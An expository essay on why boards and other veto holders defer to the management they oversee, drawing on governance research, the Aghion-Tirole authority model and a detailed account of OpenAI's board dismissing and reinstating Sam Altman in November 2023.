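# Why boards, trustees and outside reviewers with veto power defer to the organizations they oversee

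## Formal power, real power and how to recognize deference

Many organizations have a veto holder, a person or body outside the daily chain of command with the formal right to block decisions or remove the people who make them. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, a hospital needs an ethics committee's approval to run a drug trial, and a listed company needs an auditor to sign its accounts. Writers on law and business have said for more than ninety years that veto holders seldom refuse the wishes of management, meaning the chief executive and senior staff who run the organization from day to day. Their point matters more now that some AI companies rely on veto holders to restrain work that the companies themselves describe as dangerous.

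The three main kinds of veto holder are boards of directors, trustees and outside reviewers. A board can refuse a budget, a merger or a pay package, can hire and fire senior managers, and answers to the stockholders. In a startup, those stockholders are often a few venture capital firms with seats on the board, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Trustees hold property or powers for a purpose set out in a founding document, and they can block uses that depart from that purpose. They are bound by the document and answer to the courts that enforce it. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at the AI company Anthropic act less directly, by electing a majority of the company's board. Outside reviewers, such as auditors and ethics committees, can withhold a signature or approval that the organization needs. They answer to a regulator or a professional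 body, and often in practice to the client who pays them.

### The board on paper and in practice

On paper, a company's board outranks its chief executive. Under the law of Delaware, where most public American companies are incorporated, a corporation's business must be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Every other state except Missouri has a similar rule, according to Bainbridge (2008), in *The New Corporate Governance in Theory and Practice*. The chief executive has only the authority that the board delegates, and the board can take it back.

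In practice, executives manage the company "under the direction of" the board, which has little choice but to delegate. Lorsch (2013), in *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms*, recalls what directors told him when he began to study them in the late 1980s. The typical board met six times a year, for about a day each time. Most directors had another full-time job, and many needed a year or more to understand the company's business. The chief executive worked on it every day, controlled what the directors read and, in almost all companies then, also chaired the board and so set its agenda. The directors could fire the chief executive or cut his pay, but they couldn't threaten to do so at every disagreement, and Lorsch concluded that this legal power was of limited use for ordinary influence.

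Formal authority is the right, under law, charter or contract, to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds that right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a well-known model on this distinction in 1997. A gap between the two is not in itself a fault. For example, a board that leaves pricing and recruitment to management has probably used its formal authority well.

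Deference means letting management's choice stand when the overseer would have refused it if it had full information and nothing to lose personally. A board that approves a bad acquisition because nobody showed it the target's debts has deferred, just as much as a board that knew about the debts and kept quiet. A board that approves a good acquisition without asking any questions was lucky but has not deferred, because it would have approved the acquisition with full information too.

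### From Berle and Means to Lorsch and MacIver

The modern discussion starts with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Its best-known numbers had appeared a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931), which sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who controlled them. Means defined control as the actual power to select the board. By his count, management held that power in 44% of the companies, which owned 58% of the combined wealth of all 200. A person or compact group owned half or more of the stock in only 11% of the companies.

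Means argued that managers can select the board that is supposed to supervise them because of scattered shares and the mechanics of voting. At the end of 1929, the largest stockholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned 0.34% of it, and the twenty largest together owned 2.7%. A stockholder of that size could skip the election, attend and cast a vote that had almost no effect, or sign a proxy giving the vote to a committee. Management appointed the committee, which elected the directors, so management could virtually name its own successors.

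An owner with enough money could still defeat management in a board election. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Robert Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller then wrote to the stockholders at his own considerable expense, and in 1929 his candidates won 65% of the votes cast. Means doubted whether a man with less prestige could have won with so small a stake.

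The figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and admitted to "careful guesses" for many of the rest. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, point out that only 21 of the 88 or so companies classed as management-controlled met the book's own clear test, that no stockholder held 20% of the votes. The others were presumed to be under management control, or were classed that way because the company holding the main stake was itself management-controlled. Later counts varied widely. A federal committee that studied the 200 largest companies of 1938 found no center of control in just 31% of them, while Robert Larner, using data for 1963, found no controlling owner in 85%. Cheffins and Bank still judge the separation of ownership from control a fair starting point for American companies,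 and on their evidence that seems right. A larger limitation for the study of deference is that Berle and Means counted shares, which showed why directors might owe their seats to management but not what directors did once seated.

Complaints about what directors did were already common when Douglas (1934) called the subject a popular theme in *Directors Who Do Not Direct*. One remedy proposed at the time was to fill boards with managers and others who knew the business intimately, roughly the opposite of what reformers later asked for.

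*Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971), by the Harvard Business School professor Myles Mace, drew on interviews with executives and directors. Mace found that the typical board did not set the company's objectives, strategies or policies, and that directors did not usually ask searching questions. They gave advice, acted in a crisis, and imposed some discipline on executives who knew they would have to explain themselves. But people in boardrooms can understate a board's influence as well as overstate it. In *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning*, Henke (1986) studied more than 225 American firms. Most of their chairmen indicated that the board took no part in strategic planning, but in practice it did.

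Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver used questionnaires and interviews to study a large sample of directors of public companies. Their 1989 book, *Pawns or Potentates*, concluded that chief executives had more real power over major decisions than boards did. Their most useful finding was that directors thought it improper to criticize the chief executive in a meeting or to talk among themselves without the chief executive present. Lorsch later described solidarity as a board's best practical source of power, since even a stubborn chief executive would not long resist a united board, but these norms left directors few places to unite. The Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of chief executives, replied that the research must be flawed, while large pension investors thought it was correct.

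Gordon (2007) reports in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* that independent directors, meaning board members who are not employees and have no material business tie to the company, went from about 20% of large public company boards in 1950 to about 75% in 2005. Many boards also began to meet without the chief executive. Lorsch thinks it indisputable that boards did a better job in 2012 than in 1987, and cites early results of a survey in which directors felt comfortable with the information they received. The improvement is plausible, but this evidence is weak because directors may be comfortable only because they don't know what information they lack.

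### Five stages a veto must pass

A formal right to refuse stops a bad decision only if a series of other things go right.

1. The overseer learns of the matter, in time and in enough detail.
2. The overseer can judge it, which takes expertise as well as facts.
3. The overseer is willing to object, even to people who chose, pay or befriend him.
4. The overseer has a power that fits the case. A board whose only weapon is dismissal has little to use against a mildly reckless product launch.
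5. The decision holds when management, staff or investors retaliate.

Two scandals from the early 2000s show why it helps to distinguish the stages. Lorsch read the depositions in lawsuits against the directors of Enron, an energy company, and Tyco, a conglomerate, and thought both boards were in thrall to their chief executives. But Tyco's board failed at the first stage, because the company had made questionable payments to one director and the others did not know until one of them spotted the payments in a footnote to the annual filing. Enron's directors knew about the transactions that later brought disgrace, and approved them. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, had warned the board's audit committee that some were highly risky, but the committee trusted management. More disclosure might have saved Tyco's board, while Enron's needed better judgment or more nerve. OpenAI's board reached stage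 five in November 2023, when it dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within days.

A veto has to pass all five stages, so moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer has an 80% chance of getting through each stage it reaches. The chance of stopping a bad decision is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Perfect information would make success at one stage certain and raise the figure to about 41%. A reform that fixes only one stage therefore helps, but usually less than its supporters hoped.

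After an account of the OpenAI case, the sections below take the stages in this order.

### Why rare refusals prove little

A board that has approved 98 of the last 100 proposals is not necessarily a rubber stamp, so counting vetoes is an unreliable way to measure deference.

A board that approves every proposal is not necessarily deferring to management. It may agree with management, which is likely if it picked a chief executive to carry out a plan it likes. Management may also drop proposals it expects to lose, which is how the discipline Mace described would work. Or a director may call the chief executive a week before the meeting and get the plan changed, and the board then passes the amended version without objection.

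Counting a board's refusals can give a badly misleading picture of how much it defers. Imagine two companies where managers think up 100 proposals each year, 20 of which a fully informed and fearless board would refuse. At the first company, management knows the board is tough and drops 18 of the 20 before submitting the rest. The board refuses the remaining two, which makes 2 refusals in 82 proposals, or 2.4%. At the second company, management submits all 100 to a board that reads little and dislikes quarrels. It refuses only two of the 20, for a rate of 2%. The refusal rates are almost the same, even though the second board deferred 18 times and the first never did.

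Any passive board can claim that its mere presence keeps management honest. The number of vetoes cannot disprove this, so testing the claim requires other evidence.

Board minutes are one source of evidence on deference. *What do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, examines the minutes of companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The sample covers 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's digest of the study, also titled *What do Boards Really Do?*. Boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3% of the issues they discussed. They also asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%, which a count of vetoes would miss. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or failed to vote with the chief executive,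 a figure that is much higher partly because one meeting covers several issues. The boards were therefore active, but management presented only one option on 99% of issues, so they acted within limits that management had set. About nine state-linked companies in one country are also a thin basis for generalizing, and minutes omit the proposals that management never brought and the telephone calls that changed others.

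Where rules force companies to publish directors' objections, researchers can use the records to see which directors object, over what, and what happens to them afterwards. If objectors regularly lose their seats, that may help explain why their colleagues stay silent. The records still miss any objections that directors kept to themselves.

Experiments come closest to measuring deference as defined here, because the experimenter knows the right answer. If two groups of auditors receive the same accounts, and only one group is told that the client will decide whether to rehire them, any difference in their verdicts comes from the incentive. Experiments are less realistic, however, because participants have no career or friendships at stake.

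Changes in who appoints the overseer can also help distinguish deference from agreement. If refusals rise after management loses its say over appointments, while the business and its proposals stay much the same, then agreement probably doesn't fully explain the earlier approvals. But companies seldom change their boards at random. A firm in difficulty may recruit tougher directors and also face harder decisions, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2010), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, treat this as a basic difficulty of the whole field, since the same forces shape who sits on a board and what it does. The more persuasive studies therefore look for changes imposed from outside, such as a new law or stock exchange rule that altered many boards at once, whether or not a given company wanted it.

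## The OpenAI board's reversal in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were giving up their seats. No court, regulator or stockholder had overruled them. Much of what happened in those days is now public because several participants testified under oath in a later lawsuit.

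### A board that answered to no investor

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, the board moved the operating business into a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's directors controlled. Investors and employees in this "capped profit" company could receive profits up to a set multiple of their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary.

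That stake gave Microsoft no vote on who sat on the board. Only the directors could elect or remove a director. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, their only duty was to the nonprofit's mission of building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at or above human level, that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Rockefeller, with 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, could ask other stockholders for their votes. Microsoft had more than three times that share, but no other investor in OpenAI had a vote to give it.

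The board had six members on the morning of 17 November. Altman, Brockman (who chaired it) and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of them held equity in OpenAI. Removing Altman took four votes, so the independent directors needed Sutskever's vote.

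### The memo and the vote of 16 November

The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his testimony on 1 October 2025 in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's suit against OpenAI and its leaders. Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. That changed when several directors left in quick succession.

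After Sutskever raised his concerns with the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo and on its first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

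The other directors had their own reasons. Toner testified that no single event caused the decision, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. The directors cited "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight. Toner also testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied the dishonesty. She also spoke of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board meaningfully oversaw the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were rising, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman told the same court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and blamed misunderstandings.

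On 16 November the four directors voted to dismiss Altman and to make Murati interim chief executive.

### From Friday to Wednesday

At noon on Friday the directors told Altman of their decision in a video call, without Brockman. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman later testified that he told them it was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they answered it was too late to stop. Immediately afterward, OpenAI (2023) announced publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no example. The board expected "a seamless transition" under Murati and expected Brockman to give up the chair but keep his job. Brockman resigned in protest the same day.

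Microsoft learned of Altman's firing only minutes before the public did. It quickly said it was committed to OpenAI and to Murati, but privately it pressed hard for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led other investors in campaigning to bring him back. McCauley later testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup".

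OpenAI's own executives were just as hostile. They told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of breaching their fiduciary duty, the legal duty of care and loyalty, and argued that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that this was Toner and remembered her putting it even more bluntly. At one meeting, the executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or else the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

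Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. Toner has since rejected his account.

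On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the livestreaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff the four directors called Altman's removal "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in an open letter to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

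Sutskever's change of sides embarrassed the board, but with Altman and Brockman gone, the other three of its four members, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could still outvote him. They had the same legal right to keep Altman out on Monday as on Friday. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI HQ*, and the news spread worldwide on Wednesday.

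### The terms of the settlement

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not at first regain their board seats. Murati returned to her old post.

On 29 November, Altman and Taylor also told staff that Microsoft would have an observer who could attend board meetings but not vote (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*). The new board promised an independent review of the events. Taylor and Summers formed the committee in charge of the review and chose the law firm WilmerHale, which began work on 8 December.

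The old board therefore won some concessions in return for giving in. One of its members kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board for more than three months, and lawyers would examine what had happened. But California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Altman's conditions for returning included the departure of the original board, and that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped vet the new one. If so, Altman helped choose the people who would oversee the review of his own conduct.

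### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, which partly supported both the old board and Sam Altman.

The lawyers found that the old board's public statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and its reasons, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the review also concluded the directors had acted in good faith.

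The lawyers found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The directors had believed that dismissing him would ease internal management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. The lawyers also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

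The review found that the board was free to fire Altman but not obliged to, which leaves open whether firing him was wise. Boards may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust, and they seldom wait until his conduct leaves them no choice. Readers have sometimes read too much into the finding. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took the review to mean that the board should not have fired Altman.

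The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers as causes. This fits the first page of Sutskever's memo. Despite an apparent conflict, it can also be reconciled with McCauley's worry about safety, because a board that doubts what its chief executive tells it may have no complaint about any particular product and still conclude that it can't oversee safety.

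OpenAI never published a written report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted at the time. The summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust, so outsiders cannot check which incidents the lawyers examined or how they weighed them. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too far removed from the review to judge it. After the review, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat. Any other result would have undone the settlement that put Taylor and Summers on the board.

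### Why the board gave way

Many observers blame the board's own conduct. Sutskever partly agreed, testifying under oath that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". His testimony about the evidence was more damaging. The memo claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't ask Brockman about a claim that a previous employer had essentially fired Brockman. The memo also accused Altman of lying about an internal review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

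The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever could not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to them. When the lawyer asked why he had not done so himself, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He had come to see secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

The accusations may still have been true, but the directors had little they could defend in public once people began to ask questions. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that they had good reasons but lost because they executed the plan badly and would not explain themselves. He thinks the dismissal would have held if they had given their reasons from the start.

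Murati's conduct supports this view. She had supplied most of the directors' evidence and they had chosen her as interim chief executive, but Toner testified that she was "remarkably passive" afterwards and showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. By Toner's account, reported by The Verge (2026), Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and failed to see that her own support would legitimize it. Murati was also texting Altman. When he asked if things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The directors could hardly publish screenshots that Murati had supplied without exposing her, which may explain some of their silence.

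They had also misjudged the staff. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not "to feel strongly either way".

Others think that no board could have held out, however well it prepared. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) called Microsoft "clearly the power player", though Microsoft had no vote on the board. On this view, directors who owe nothing to investors can ignore the investors' losses, but they cannot make employees stay. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have built much the same technology there, with no nonprofit board above them. The directors would have kept full control of OpenAI, but it would have had few employees left. For a board that cared only about the mission, that outcome was arguably worse than Altman's return.

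Sutskever gave much the same reason for his own reversal. At the trial in May 2026 he testified that he had backed Altman's reinstatement to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but it "definitely" would not have done so at that point. He also denied having worried about losing his equity.

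His testimony deserves some caution, since he still had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. It is also direct evidence about only one director. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held no equity, so fear for their shares cannot explain why they gave in. Toner's reply to the executives suggests she, at least, was prepared to lose the company if she had to.

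Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Altman boasted afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single one, but this doesn't show whether the threat was serious, because the board gave in before anyone had to act on it. The strength of the threat also depended partly on the board, since employees might have been slower to sign if they had seen evidence of lying and heard Murati confirm it. It seems likely that the board lost its potential allies over the weekend because it was poorly prepared and stayed silent, and that by Monday no explanation would have been enough. It is much harder to say whether a well-prepared board would have won, since Microsoft, the investors and many employees would still have had strong reasons to want Altman back.

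Altman's supporters think the dismissal was a mistake that the board rightly corrected. The new board also endorsed his return. Fried and Reiter, law scholars at Harvard, don't claim to know the directors' motives, but they argue that the attempt to remove Altman defeated its own purpose. It nearly wiped out the investors and ended with Altman in charge, all but one of the old directors gone, and reportedly safety-minded researchers such as Sutskever and Murati leaving to start competing ventures.

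This is a serious criticism of the decision to act, but much of the damage came from the board's losing. If the dismissal had held, Altman would have been the one to leave. The departures are also weak evidence. Sutskever stayed until about May 2024 and testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Even if the dismissal was a mistake, that alone does not explain the reversal, since boards often stick to their mistakes. One would have to show that the directors changed their minds about Altman, and Sutskever's testimony suggests that he did not. When a lawyer asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he answered no, adding only that he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

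The reversal would count as deference if the directors gave way for fear of a personal loss. But the collapse of OpenAI would have been a loss to the mission as well as to the directors, so a director who gave way to prevent it may have been making the best choice available. On that reading, the board's judgment of Altman never changed, but his supporters had made acting on it too damaging.

### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

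Most of this testimony comes from a trial in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. The events of November 2023 were presented as evidence of Altman's character and of Microsoft's influence over the company.

On 18 May 2026 the jury decided in favor of Altman and OpenAI. It found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline set by the statute of limitations. It therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors, or whether they were right to dismiss him or to take him back. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

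## How control of information turns a veto into a formality

OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to overrule Altman, but by their own account they often didn't know what he was doing. That is a failure at the first of the five stages. Economists call it information asymmetry when management knows facts that bear on a decision and the overseer does not. This asymmetry can make a veto nearly useless even if the overseer is conscientious and nobody lies to it.

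### Approving what the overseer has not checked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a sensible overseer often approves proposals it hasn't examined. In the paper's model, a principal holds formal authority, and an agent looks into possible projects and recommends one. The paper's first example of such a pair is a board and its management.

The organization can carry out at most one project. At the start all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither side would pick one at random. The overseer then learns the facts about every project with probability E, and management learns them with probability e. Each side can raise its probability by working harder.

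An overseer that learns the facts picks the project it likes best, which is worth B to it. Otherwise it can only accept or refuse what management recommends. Management recommends its own favorite, which also suits the overseer with probability α. In the simplest version of the model, an unsuitable project brings the overseer nothing but does it no harm. If neither side learns anything, no project goes ahead. The overseer's expected payoff is therefore:

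E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of the overseer's effort

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.2, e is 0.8 and α is 0.7.

| What happens | Probability | Average value to the overseer | Contribution to its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows the facts and decides | 0.20 | B | 0.200B |
| Only management knows, and the overseer approves unseen | 0.64 | 0.7B | 0.448B |
| Neither side knows, and nothing happens | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

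Not counting its effort, the overseer gains 0.648B if it approves whatever it has not checked. It would gain only 0.2B if it refused instead, so approving is a much better policy.

It also produces a lot of deference, even though nobody in the example is lazy or afraid. Out of every 100 proposals that management makes, 30 don't suit the overseer. The overseer knows enough to stop six of them and approves the other 24, which it would have refused with full information.

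The overseer could study harder, but the more it trusts management, the less it gains by doing so. Knowing the facts instead of relying on management is worth (1 − αe)·B, which is 0.44B here. If α were only 0.3, it would be worth 0.76B. Board members have another reason to study less, because a director who reads the papers closely does all of that work while the other directors share the benefit. Aghion and Tirole show that splitting the benefit among several principals can leave them less informed as a group than a single principal would be, though this depends on how steeply the burden of effort rises.

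A shortage of time has a similar effect. An overseer responsible for many activities learns less about each. When a decision is urgent, each day spent checking it reduces the project's value, so the overseer looks briefly and approves. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. They also suggest, without a formal model, that a manager with an unwelcome project might submit it late to escape scrutiny. An alert overseer would then give late proposals more attention.

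Ignorance has one advantage for the overseer, because it encourages management to do its own research. That research benefits management only if the overseer doesn't step in and choose for itself, so the reward is proportional to 1 − E. If E rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward would halve and management would probably bring fewer good ideas. An overseer may therefore benefit from building a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because an overseer that holds back on purpose knows what it is letting through.

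### When a wrong approval does serious damage

The result changes if management's project can hurt the overseer. To extend the basic model, suppose the project causes the overseer a loss L whenever their interests diverge. Approving a proposal unseen is then worth αB − (1 − α)L on average, so the overseer gains from it only if L is below αB/(1 − α). With α at 0.7, that limit is about 2.3B. If L were 5B, an overseer that still approved proposals it hadn't checked would end up about 0.31B worse off overall, while one that refused them would still gain 0.2B.

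On these numbers, a board that blindly approves pricing decisions is behaving sensibly, because a bad price costs roughly what a good one earns. But if an overseer exists to prevent a rare disaster, and that disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as a successful project does good, blind approval makes sense only when α is above 99%. Such an overseer should normally treat missing information as a reason to refuse.

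An overseer can also get information by withholding approval. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed principal who fears one harmful project can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. This works only with what they call hard information, which the principal can verify immediately. An overseer can check a safety committee's signed minutes, but if management merely says that the committee has approved something, the overseer has to take management's word for it.

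The weak point in all these calculations is α, how often management's wishes match the overseer's. The overseer can't observe this directly, so it has to judge from experience, much of which consists of what management has told it. If it believes α is 0.7 when the true value is 0.4, it will tolerate a possible loss of up to about 2.3B, when the limit should be about 0.7B.

### Telling a strict board less

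Management also has some control over E, because it often knows things that would make the overseer's inquiries easier, such as which options are worth looking at, and can withhold them. Aghion and Tirole work out when it will. Suppose, as before, that the overseer's favorite project suits management 70% of the time. Management then gets what it wants 70% of the time if the overseer knows the facts. If the overseer knows nothing, management gets what it wants whenever it has done its own research, which is 80% of the time, so it does better to keep quiet. This reason for silence grows stronger as the two sides' interests overlap less, which is also when the overseer most needs the information. A manager whom nobody could overrule would have no such reason, so in this model the veto can deprive the overseer of information.

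Adams and Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a board friendly to management can be the better choice. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells it what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also supervise him more closely. He may therefore be reluctant to share information with an independent board, which is a tougher monitor.

Suppose a lenient board hears about 80% of a company's serious problems and acts on half of those, so it deals with 40% of the total. A strict board acts on every problem it hears about, but the chief executive has become careful about what to report, and the board hears about only 30%. The strict board deals with fewer problems and doesn't know about most of the ones it misses.

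This is a theoretical possibility and doesn't show that friendly boards are generally better. The argument depends on the chief executive controlling what the board learns and wanting its advice. A board with its own staff, or with regular reports that management can't edit, could be strict without losing as much information. An overseer with no useful advice to offer may be worse off than the model implies, since the chief executive gets nothing in return for being candid. The argument is also some reason to assign advising and monitoring to different bodies, and Adams and Ferreira compare single and dual board systems.

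### Minutes from eleven Israeli companies

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study of Israeli board minutes offers a rare look at what management puts before a board. They obtained 4,758 pages of uncensored minutes from eleven companies, nine wholly state-owned and two about half state-owned. The minutes cover a year at each company and contain 2,459 decisions and updates. Schwartz-Ziv coded each one by hand, recording whether the directors saw more than one option, asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

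Directors almost never had more than one option to consider, and even at the company where they most often did, it happened less than 5% of the time. In the final version of their study (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. The abstract of their 2011 working paper gives 3.3%, but that matches a different figure in the paper's text, the share of cases in which directors did not vote unanimously.

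Most of the 2.5% was partial disagreement. Boards voted outright against management in 0.9% of decisions. They rejected proposals about personnel and benefits more often (4.5%) than proposals about the business itself (1%). This may be because directors felt able to judge a pay rise but had to rely on management about a project, although other explanations are possible.

One company lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. The chief executive kept the board informed about the candidates, but he made the choice himself and only afterward told the directors, as an update. They approved the legal papers two meetings later.

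Directors shared the blame with management for the lack of options. Some asked for alternatives, but usually wanted management to mark the one it preferred. In one dispute over accounting assumptions, a board refused for months to choose between two sets and told the parties to agree among themselves.

Another chief executive was good at launching projects and poor at running the company day to day. He regularly reported operating figures to the board but stopped when they became bad enough. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found a position elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. His behavior was close to what Adams and Ferreira predict, but withholding information has a limit when a board is used to receiving it. Directors can notice that a report is missing only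 if they have received such reports before.

Government ministers appointed these directors, and the companies paid them between $185 and $350 a meeting. They had little to fear from the chief executive, so worry about losing their seats probably doesn't explain why they so rarely voted against him. Management's control over information is a better explanation, but directors who simply agreed with management would have voted the same way, and the minutes don't show which was the case. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think the patterns hold at other companies because interviews with directors of large American firms gave similar results.

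### What OpenAI's directors did not know

Helen Toner's complaints went beyond the launch of ChatGPT. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things" and in some cases lying outright, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Two years later, she told the court in Musk's lawsuit that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal.

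*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes three more cases.

- In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without that committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board.
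- The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million. OpenAI's own investors would not share in its profits. Altman said that he didn't benefit from the fund.

Altman denied at the trial that he had tried to deceive the board, and some colleagues defended him. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a post that the record would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Zvi quotes the post and disputes it.

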